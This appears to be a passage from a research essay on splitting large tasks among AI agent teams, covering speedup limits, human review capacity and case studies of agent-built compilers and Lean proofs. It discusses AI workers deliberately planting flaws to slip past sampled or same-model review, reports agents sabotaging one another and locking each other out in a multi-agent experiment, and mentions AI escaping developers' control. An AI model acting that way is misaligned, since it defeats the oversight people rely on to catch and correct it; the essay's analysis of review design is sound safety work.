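| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 18.0 | 24.0 | 1.33 | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.8 | 52.4 | 0.86 | 2.6 |

Each run ended when the agent decided it was done, and the teams' programs passed 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests, so these values of σ are slightly unfair to the teams. The benchmarks differ because NL2Repo tests each module separately, while ProgramBench tests the whole program, which can't run until an agent writes the file that connects the modules. After five minutes on NL2Repo, the teams passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for one agent. On ProgramBench, the teams' main agents wrote the connecting file at a median of 11.6 minutes,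 compared with 9.0 for the single agents.

Longer jobs may suit teams better. Lyu and colleagues made agents keep working on three hard tasks until a budget of several hours ran out. On a viewer for comparing files, a GPT-5.6 Sol team ended clearly ahead of a single agent at the same cost and in less than half the time. On a compiler, the team ended behind. Three tasks are too few to show which result is typical.

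Larger teams have not shown proportionally larger savings. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the AI service Kimi, reports that using up to 100 subagents cut critical steps on wide web searches by a factor of 3 to 4.5, and calendar time by a factor of up to 4.5. Critical steps are the orchestrator's steps plus those of its slowest subagent, summed over all stages. If all 100 subagents were working, a 4.5-fold speedup would imply, under Amdahl's law, that about a fifth of the work is sequential, and even unlimited workers would give only a 4.7-fold speedup. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, Kimi's guide to a newer model that can run 300 subagents, gives the same range, but the figure may be left over from the older model.

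*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number because it divided the work better. The paper measures time saved by dividing the time the team's steps would take in sequence by the time the team actually took. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) warns that redundant subagents can inflate speedups of this kind. If ten workers run the same search, the ratio is close to 10, even though the answer arrives no sooner than it would with one worker.

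### Many workers on one research problem

Work on an open question divides less predictably than a list of subtasks. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) begins by contrasting research with manufacturing. A company that doubles all its factories can at least make twice as many goods, but a research programme that doubles its teams may get the same paper twice, and the second copy is nearly worthless.

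Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and usually assume that N researchers make progress N^λ times as fast as one, with λ below 1. At λ = 0.7, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Some forecasts of AI progress use this value, which comes from an earlier model of AI takeoff and not from measurements of AI teams. The value strongly affects their results. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress in AI software accelerates only if a parameter r is above 1, and a lower λ reduces r.

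The exponent and Amdahl's law agree for small teams and then diverge:

| Workers | Speedup if 10% is sequential | Speedup if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 126 |

Most of the measured teams had ten or fewer agents, where the two formulas are almost impossible to tell apart, so those results are not enough to predict how fast a thousand agents would go. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* says the penalty may grow with the number of workers, which would make a constant λ too optimistic for very large teams. But Trammell treats the ability to divide and recombine work as a technology that can improve, and gives agent teams as an example. He argues that in the past, a shortage of researchers and equipment usually held research back more than the difficulty of dividing it. Automated research could reverse that by increasing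 the supply very quickly.

Diminishing returns to parallel research make a high κ less damaging. Suppose two projects have equal compute and spend all of it on parallel research, but one uses a decomposed approach with κ = 4, which is like having a quarter as many researchers. At λ = 0.7, its progress is 4^0.7, or about 2.6, times slower rather than 4 times, because the rival's extra researchers spend much of their time repeating each other's work. This illustration fails if the decomposed approach also lengthens the critical path.

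### Paying for faster output

A project can also shorten the critical path by paying for faster output from the same model, which AI companies sell at a higher price per token. Splitting the work changes which setup gains most from this. Suppose, using invented prices, that output costs twice as much at twice the speed. On the database project, the unified agent's bill would double and its time would fall from 1,000 hours to 500.

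The decomposed version needs the faster output only on its critical path, which is 400 of its 4,000 hours. Its cost rises by 10%, and if it has enough workers, its time falls from 400 hours to 200. σ stays at 0.4, but the decomposed version now costs 2.2 times as much as the unified agent instead of 4 times. In practice, the saving would be smaller, because other chains of steps nearly as long would soon become the critical path, and the project would have to pay extra to speed those up too. Faster output also doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for a web page to load or a test to finish.

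### Steps in the physical world

Some steps, such as growing cells or manufacturing and shipping a part, take a team as long as they take a unified agent. If the database engine has to pass a 60-day endurance test on real disks once the design is finished, the unified agent's schedule grows from 42 days to 102, and the two decomposed versions from the earlier example grow from 34 and 87 days to 94 and 147. Their slowdowns change from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 2.1 to 1.4. In general, if physical steps take up a share f of the unified agent's schedule, the slowdown for the whole project is f + (1 − f)σ, where σ is the slowdown for the rest of the work.

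The slowdown ratio's move towards 1 can be misleading in a race, because the slower version still finishes 45 days after the unified agent. That gap narrows only if the two kinds of work can overlap. If the 60 days are instead a delivery time for special disks, and the design can continue during delivery, the unified agent finishes its design before the disks arrive and has to wait. The 34-day version then finishes no later than the unified agent, and the 87-day version finishes 27 days late instead of 45.

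Long physical steps might also limit even very capable AI to moderate speedups in some sciences. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could compress up to a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* attributes this limit to steps that must happen one after another. A century in five to ten years is a speedup of 10 to 20 times, the most Amdahl's law allows when 5–10% of the work is sequential.

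AI research has a similar problem, because testing ideas takes experiments that need a lot of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far extra thinking can replace those experiments. If it can replace very little, a unified agent and a team with the same chips will both spend most of their time waiting for results, and σ will be close to 1.

Splitting the work can still change how many rounds of experiments a project needs. A team might design ten variants of the storage format at once and test them all in the same 60 days, while a unified agent tries them one after another. But if a worker who saw only part of the design orders the wrong disks, the project has to wait for a second delivery.

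## How human review limits the pace

Extra reviewers are hard to find at short notice, so a project needs to know how long the ones it has will take. If people check the steps, the time depends on four numbers:

days of review = (checks × minutes per check) / (reviewers × minutes per day)

If people spend five minutes checking each of the 1,111,111 steps in the illustrative tree, the review takes about 5.6 million minutes. Two hundred reviewers working six hours a day supply 72,000 minutes a day, so they would need 77 working days, or more than 15 weeks. AI workers that need a few seconds per step could get through the tree's seven levels in about a minute if enough of them ran at once.

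Six hours of review a day is also optimistic for people who have other duties. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week. At eight hours a week each, the 200 reviewers would need 58 weeks.

The formula assumes that reviewers always have something to read. In practice, pieces arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms even when reviewers can keep up on average. In the simplest queueing model, a lone reviewer who averages five minutes a piece and is busy 90% of the time returns a piece after an average of 50 minutes. If the reviewer is busy 98% of the time, the average is more than four hours. A large group sharing one queue has much shorter waits, but only if any reviewer can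 judge any piece. A project in a hurry therefore needs more reviewers than the formula gives.

### Checking fewer steps

Most projects will try to cut the number of checks before they look for more reviewers. The table applies the formula to the same tree and 200 reviewers, using invented figures for how much people must still read under each method.

| What people check | Checks | Minutes each | Days |
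|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,111,111 | 5 | 77 |
| A random 1% of steps | 11,111 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Only the instructions passed down the tree | 111,111 | 10 | 15 |
| Only steps that an AI reviewer flags | about 56,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Only the 5% of steps that no program can test | about 56,000 | 5 | 4 |

A random sample measures an average well. If 2% of all the steps are wrong, reviewers who read 11,111 of them will find about 222 errors, and their estimate will almost certainly fall between 1.7% and 2.3%. But if exactly one step contains a fatal flaw, the sample will include it only 1% of the time. To have a 90% chance of reading that step, the reviewers would have to read 90% of the tree. Even finding no errors in 11,111 steps is compatible with about 300 errors in the whole tree.

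Sampling does better against an AI worker that has to plant many flaws to succeed. With 100 planted flaws, a random 1% sample catches at least one 63% of the time, and one may be enough to stop the project and start an investigation. Choosing the sample deliberately also helps. If only 1% of the steps in the database project can lose a confirmed record, reading all of those takes as long as reading a random 1% and covers every place where that failure could start. This works only if reviewers know which steps are dangerous, and a planted flaw is most likely to be in a step they didn't think to check.

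Reviewers who check only specifications and interfaces read the instructions that each worker above the lowest level writes for its ten assistants. They can then judge whether the pieces would fit together, but not whether the assistants followed the instructions. Many developers already review in roughly this way. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said that AI now handles the small problems, which leaves them free to think about the design. The volume of AI-written code also forces the change. Somebody or something else still has to check the million answers at the lowest level.

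An AI reviewer can read every step and pass the doubtful ones to people. Suppose 1,000 of the tree's steps are wrong, and the AI flags 900 of them along with 5% of the sound ones. People then read about 56,000 steps in four days, and 100 wrong steps never reach them. A single fatal flaw has a 90% chance of reaching a person, against 1% with the random sample, for about five times as much human time. But only one flagged step in 63 is wrong, and people who approve dozens in a row may well stop reading carefully. The 90% figure also holds only for ordinary mistakes. An AI worker that plants a flaw on purpose could choose a kind that AI reviewers tend to miss, especially if the reviewer is a copy of the same model. In debate, a judge rules on one path down the tree, which reduces the reading much further but relies on an opponent that can find the flaw.

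Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how one of its teams came to rely on this sort of filter. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made on a backlog of coding tasks and marked the ones that needed human input. They then taught the agents to bring them that kind of decision. Anthropic recommends giving agents more independence one type of task at a time, after repeated successes, and its engineers have let agents handle 500 bug fixes on their own. The article shows that the method saves attention, but it gives no error rates, so we can't tell from it how many mistakes get through. The method also starts with a period of full review, which a project in a race would want to complete early.

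When programs can check most of the steps, people review only the rest. The four days in the table's last row don't include the work of writing the tests or deciding whether passing them is enough. Proof checkers leave the least to review, because people need to read only the statement of a theorem, not its proof.

### What happened when AI wrote most of the code

The staffing formula already applies at software companies. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period,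 AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
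| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that people read closely still take longer than they used to. Before the increase, nine in ten of those that drew a human comment finished within about 63 hours of the first line of code. This figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Company-wide times recovered in early 2026 because more of the work skipped close human review, not because people reviewed faster.

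He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took about 20% longer to finish. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. The comparison relies on the company's own labels for AI-written work, and harder tasks might have been more likely to get the label. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), however, analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

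When people read less of the code, the company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss security incidents and slow-building problems. The measures are also averages, so they are much less useful to a project that fears a single fatal mistake than to a company that can fix its mistakes next week.

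Adding an AI reviewer does not reliably reduce human reviewers' workload either. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied the introduction of GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 3,937 open-source projects with about 975,000 pull requests. They compared 689 maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) who adopted the tool against maintainers who had not yet adopted it. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, apparently because quick feedback encouraged people to submit more.

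Pull requests from human accounts merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them, and those from automated accounts merged more slowly. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, so this is weak evidence about modern AI agents. The advantage of AI review was largest for small changes, which is mildly encouraging for decomposition. A planned project wouldn't have to accept extra submissions from volunteers, so its review load wouldn't necessarily rise in the same way.

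Other evidence is also mixed. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, although many thought it improved quality and speed. People with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to turn to AI, which would hide some of the benefit. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) describes earlier studies in which AI reviewers reduced manual effort but added comments without shortening the wait. This may be partly because many AI comments aren't worth acting on. In the open-source conversations, developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, significantly less than the share they adopted from people.

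AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75% by 2026, and human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. In October 2026, Google's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that month that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

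The 88% is a share of changes, not hours, so a change that took a person two minutes counts the same as one that took two days. It also includes steering as well as review. Still, it suggests that a project would save little by removing people only from the kinds of work that already run without them. If the same share applied to the illustrative tree, skipping review on the other 12% of steps would cut the 77 days of review to 68.

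### Reviews that hold up the next step

How much these days of review add to σ depends on whether the work stops for them. A review blocks when the next step can't start until a person approves the last one. Otherwise, workers carry on while people read, and go back if a reviewer finds a fault. C is again the length of the machines' critical path, here in days, and R is the days of review from the staffing formula. If every review blocks, the project takes C + R days. If the reviews run alongside the work, it takes at best the longer of C and R, plus any time spent redoing work.

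In the invented database project, the unified agent needs 42 days, C is 17 days, and one engineer reviews for 40 hours a week.

| Total review | If every review blocks | If reviews run alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 34 days, σ = 0.8 | 18 days, σ = 0.4 |
| 400 hours | 87 days, σ = 2.1 | 70 days, σ = 1.7 |

Running review alongside the work halves the schedule if review takes 100 hours, but saves only 17 days if it takes 400, because the engineer would still be reading for ten weeks. The figures in the last column are best cases, since the engineer can't read the final piece until it is written.

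If work continues during a review, some of it has to be discarded when the reviewer rejects something. Suppose each review takes two days and one in ten ends in a rejection. If the work waits for every review, ten reviews in a row add 20 days. If it continues, each rejection wastes about two days of later work, so the ten reviews add only two days on average. The discarded work raises κ a little, but in a race the time saved is usually worth it.

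Letting work continue before it has been reviewed is a bad idea for steps that nobody can undo. Workers can safely write the recovery code while the engineer reads the storage design, but they shouldn't delete the customers' old database until the engineer has approved the transfer to the new one. Reviewing afterwards also gives an AI worker with bad intentions time to act before anyone reads what it did. A project could therefore require approval before the few irreversible steps and before anything that gives workers new access, and let work continue during the other reviews.

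Some of Anthropic's teams have agents save up their questions so that a person can answer them in one pass. This reduces interruptions, but early questions wait until the whole batch is ready, so it suits reviews that run alongside the work better than reviews that block it. Other teams limit how much work the agents do each day to keep the review load sustainable. That is sensible for a company that wants its staff to stay engaged, but it limits the agents to the reviewers' pace, which a racing project is trying to avoid.

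### When reviewers lack the expertise

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers will recognise a bad step when they read it. Critics of decomposition object that people can't judge work beyond their expertise, however small the pieces, because much of expertise is knowing which questions to ask. For example, a disk may report that it has written a record that is still in its temporary memory, where a power cut would erase it. A reviewer who doesn't know this could approve every step of flawed recovery code. Even experts miss subtle flaws in short arguments. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one found the mistake. Kempe made that mistake unintentionally, and a worker trying to deceive reviewers could hide a flaw much better.

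Defenders reply that smaller claims and adversarial critics let people judge more than they otherwise could. The reviewer may never think to ask about the disk's temporary memory, but a second AI, rewarded for finding faults, can point out that cutting the power at a particular moment erases a particular record. The reviewer can then test that claim without having known where to look. Defenders add that designing a slow chip to look fast takes much more skill than following a good explanation of why it is slow.

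*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) provides some experimental support for this. People answered questions about stories they had not read, while two AI models that had read them argued for opposite answers. They answered 88% correctly, compared with 60% when they had no help. But these people lacked only the text, which the debaters could quote to them. Someone who lacks years of training in chip design is in a harder position, because quotations can't supply that training. Rebuttals also left many mistakes uncorrected in Ought's film-review experiment. The studies of companies and open-source projects don't settle the matter, because they measured speed, coverage and opinions, not how many known errors people caught with and without AI help.

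Reviewers' expertise may also decline. Half of the developers who answered that question in the Newman survey said that code review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code, while 28% disagreed. If reviewing AI-written work teaches people less, the project will have fewer good reviewers later. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory, based on engineering blogs and online discussions, that AI can make review better or worse depending on the team's expertise and how it organises reviewing. The theory is based on opinions rather than measurements, but it fits the case of the disk, where one knowledgeable reviewer would be more useful than 20 others.

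A shortage of specialists can lengthen the schedule even when there are many reviewers. Suppose 10% of the steps in the illustrative tree concern disks, and only 10 of the 200 reviewers understand them. The other 190 finish their share in 73 days, but the ten specialists need 154 days. AI critics could help by letting the other reviewers judge some of those steps, though reading the critics' objections also takes time. If critics object to one step in 20 across the tree and each objection takes 30 minutes to settle, the 200 reviewers need 23 days for the objections alone.

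## What large decomposed projects have cost

In three large projects in 2026, a program did most of the checking that would otherwise have waited for human reviewers. In February, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. In September, Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In October, the startup Axiom Math published a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

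| | C compiler | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | Dozens | Dozens |
| Calendar time | 2 weeks | 11 days | 24 days |
| Compute | 2 billion input and 140 million output tokens, just under $20,000 | About 6 billion output tokens | Perhaps 20 billion output tokens (extrapolated) |
| Result | 100,000 lines of code | 13 million lines of proof | 43.1 million lines of proof |
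| What people did | One researcher built the tests and tools | A small team set up the run and occasionally suggested priorities | Up to 31 people directed the agents |
| The same work by people | Well over $20,000 | Years | No serious attempt |

The extrapolated figure assumes that Axiom's agents wrote as many tokens per line of proof as Anthropic's did, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

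### A compiler with tests as the reviewer

Each of Carlini's agents ran in a loop in which it picked a task, claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged the result and started again in a new session with an empty memory. No agent was in charge, and the agents could not message each other. The nearly 2,000 sessions cost about $10 each, and an average session read a million tokens and wrote 70,000. Carlini noticed that agents new to the code spent a lot of time finding their way around it, which is probably part of why they read 14 tokens for every one they wrote.

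Tests took the place of a reviewer, and Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests and the tools around the agents. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. The agents could not divide up the job of compiling the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini got around this with GCC, a long-established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the problem was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. The agents could then work in parallel again, each on a different bug in different files. This depended on a person finding a way to divide the task and on having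 a finished compiler to compare against.

The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but it still has serious defects. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. The agents' own assembler and linker, the tools that finish the translation, were still buggy. The compiler also turned one piece of code needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs into over 60 kilobytes, when the limit is 32, so it calls GCC for that step.

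Carlini tried hard to fix several of these defects but mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked. The $20,000 therefore paid for an unfinished compiler. The cost of a finished one is unknown, and more attempts by the same model might never have fixed the oversized piece of code.

### Why the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem takes 129 pages and relies on much earlier mathematics. Anthropic's agents had to rewrite all of this in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They could start from Mathlib, a large library of proofs that Lean users had already written.

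The agents made some progress in their early attempts, then lost track of what the project had proved and what it still needed. They also stopped working together effectively. Those attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated code. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group led by Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, describes Prove2Me's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

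Each entry in this shared dependency graph is one statement to prove. An agent can prove the statement, or show that it follows from two or three simpler statements and post those as new entries. Any other agent can search the graph for entries that still need a proof. An agent that forgets the state of the project can therefore look it up, and nobody has to write a summary for the next worker.

The graph also shortens the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Lean checks each entry using only the statements it depends on, so an agent can finish a proof that relies on a lemma (a smaller supporting result) while another agent is still trying to prove the lemma. On the evening of the eleventh day, the agents proved the last open statement, and the rest of the proof was complete within seconds.

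This has the same risk as letting work continue during a review, since a false lemma wastes the work built on it. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a mistake in a lemma that got past one reviewing agent on the last day. A second agent found it before anyone had started on the proof, by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

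The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take, as in the writing and coding experiments described earlier. They estimated that one step would take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes.

Keeping the entries separate led to duplication. When Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the proof, Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. About a fifth of the lines were copies, one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files, and automatically generated preambles made up 31% of the text. Much of this probably took few tokens to produce, but it makes the proof hard to maintain. Upgrading to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. That is a problem for mathematicians who want to build on the proof, but it hardly matters to someone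 who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

### What people had to check

People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. If they had spent five minutes on each of the 29,511 theorems in the proof, it would have taken about 2,460 hours by the staffing formula, which is more than a year's work for one person.

They could skip this because an error in the middle of the proof cannot change what the proof establishes. Lean rejects any proof of a false statement, and it rejects any attempt to derive the final theorem from a true but irrelevant one. The agents also had to define many advanced concepts and could have gotten one wrong, but the final theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib already defined. A wrong definition elsewhere could make the proof fail, but it could not change the theorem's meaning.

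The platform had checked the entries only one at a time, so the team still had to check the proof as a whole. The next morning it recompiled all the entries outside the platform, and a day later it built the whole proof as a single project. One outside tool then confirmed that the proof ended in the intended statement, and another, written independently of Lean's checker, verified every step. These final checks could begin only once the proof was complete, so the full schedule was closer to 13 days than 11.

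People have more to read for the classification of finite simple groups, because its statement has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in one definition could change the theorem's meaning. The definitions are still a very small part of 43 million lines.

### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November, Martin and colleagues repeated the Fermat project with 1,000 agents (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). The new run took 28.7 hours, about a ninth as long as the original. The agents wrote a third as many output tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

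The extra agents do not explain all of this. The second team ran on a newer model and received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. It had no specialised platform and no researcher steering it. One agent led the other 999, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database.

When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs stopped or had to restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the larger run, each agent had its own virtual machine. The 1,000 agents wrote about 2 billion tokens in total, an average of 19 per second each. Current models can write considerably faster, so many agents probably spent much of the time waiting for Lean or for work.

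The run reached this speed with some safety checks in place. The agents had no internet access, and a classifier examined every command and file edit before it took effect, so the 28.7 hours include any delay from those checks. A separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

Anthropic did not use a public model for the original run, so that run's real cost is uncertain. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, the output would cost about $240,000 for the first run and $80,000 for the second. The tokens the agents read would add to both costs.

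### When the published proof has gaps

Axiom's project needed more human direction. Its staff gave the agents a blueprint of the whole proof, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. If all 31 had worked every day of the 24-day run, they would have put in 744 person-days, or about three working years for one person. That is an upper limit for the run and excludes any earlier work on the blueprint.

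The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The average task would then have produced about 113,000 lines, more than the entire C compiler.

The blueprint depended on published mathematics, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow, even a published one. The agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, as well as many minor ones such as misprints. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton and colleagues found a flaw in a published argument for it and used a different route. The project also produced a new result in group theory. Axiom consulted several of the experts whose work the classification rests on.

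The length of the original proof doesn't predict well how much work it takes to formalize. The classification is more than 100 times as long as Wiles's paper, but Axiom's proof has only about three times as many lines as Anthropic's and took about twice as many days. A participant in a Lean community discussion gave a likely reason (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Fermat's Last Theorem needs a lot of advanced machinery, while the classification's arguments are more elementary but very numerous.

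### What the work would have taken people

Carlini thought that $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost to have one person write the compiler, let alone a team. At an assumed $100 an hour, $20,000 pays for 200 hours of an engineer's time, so the engineer would have to write 500 lines an hour to match the agents. This comparison slightly favors the agents because it leaves out Carlini's time and the compiler's defects.

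For Fermat's Last Theorem, the best comparison is a project at Imperial College London, led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and funded from October 2024 to September 2029. Those five years are about 166 times as long as the 11 days Anthropic's agents took. But the Imperial project plans to assume some results from the 1980s rather than finish the whole proof in that time, and it is writing general, readable mathematics that others can reuse. The agents also followed its plan for the opening steps and adapted 106 files from it and a related project. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Marwaha et al., 2026) gives another human benchmark, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers spent about 18 months putting a difficult modern theorem into Lean.

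Nobody can make a similar comparison for the finite groups. Scientific American reported in 2015 that the original proof had more than 100 authors, but they were discovering the mathematics, which is much harder than translating it. The participant in the 2024 discussion thought the proof was so long that asking people to put it into Lean would be "hopeless".

### What one agent would have needed

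None of these teams ran a unified agent on the same task, so κ is unmeasured at this scale. A unified run is also hard to define, because billions of tokens do not fit into any model's working memory. A single agent would have to write notes, clear its memory and start again, much as each of Carlini's agents did.

The last column of the table gives the κ, counted in output tokens, at which a team would be so wasteful that one agent could finish at the same time. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that one agent writes 100 tokens per second without stopping.

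| Project | Time for one agent to write the team's output | The team's time | κ for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 days | 14 days | 1.2 |
| Fermat, dozens of agents | 1.9 years | 11 days | 63 |
| Fermat, 1,000 agents | 7.6 months | 28.7 hours | 194 |

A team that used 10 times as many tokens as necessary on Fermat's Last Theorem would still have finished far sooner than one agent. Every finite κ in the benchmarks discussed earlier was at most about 10, so σ was almost certainly well below 1 for both Fermat runs.

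The compiler is a much closer case, because a single agent might have finished about as soon as the team did if it could have written the compiler with a fifth fewer tokens. The 16 agents averaged only 7 tokens per second each, so they must have spent most of the two weeks reading, running tests or idle. A single agent would also lose time to tests, which the table leaves out, so the two would actually tie at a κ higher than 1.2.

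### When no program can judge the result

These projects are a favourable sample. In each, the agents could automatically check whether their work was right, and the two proofs put known mathematics into a new form. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, but a great deal about what computers can now check. Companies are also more likely to publish projects that worked.

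Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a task without such a checker. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy adventure game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and each had its own virtual machine.

With the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, larger swarms merged a much smaller share of their changes into the game. At 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned most of them, so most of the extra agents' compute was wasted.

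Changing how the agents were organised had little effect. Some swarms were told which teams to form, such as programming, art and testing, and others had a chief executive who assigned all the work. Newer models helped. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

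All the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for people to play, their screens were confusing, and they were very hard to learn. Better coordination got more code into the game, but the agents could not test whether the game was fun. Anthropic concluded that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction, which puts people back on the critical path.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices at the same time. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents competing for limited computing capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Conflicting instructions can cause worse problems. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other, and they began sabotaging one another's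 work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the two oldest models ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end at all.

Swarms did better at finding security flaws, where one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. In a search of 15 open-source projects, 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But the swarm could look anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Anthropic judged that within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both would have found more than running either alone.

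The most relevant result for splitting work for safety comes from a test in which four agents each held some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, far more often than the small open model did in the similar test described earlier. Groups of the other Claude models were right only 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin toss between the two options. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing up the evidence lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points even with the best of these models.

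## How much delay a lead over rivals can absorb

Unlike these teams, a project attempting a pivotal act would have to finish before somebody else did. The time it can spend on splitting and checking the work depends on its lead, L, which is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is in calendar time.

### Two conditions for finishing in time

Suppose that a project has an AI system capable of the act today, and its nearest rival will have an equally capable one in L months. The act takes a unified agent T months, so the rival could finish after L + T months. The careful project starts today with a decomposed approach and finishes after σT months. It finishes first if σT is less than L + T, or

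σ < 1 + L/T

This condition assumes that the rival also has to do the work before its system matters. But a system might be dangerous as soon as it exists, for instance because it escapes its developers' control. The careful project then has only L months, and the condition is

σ < L/T

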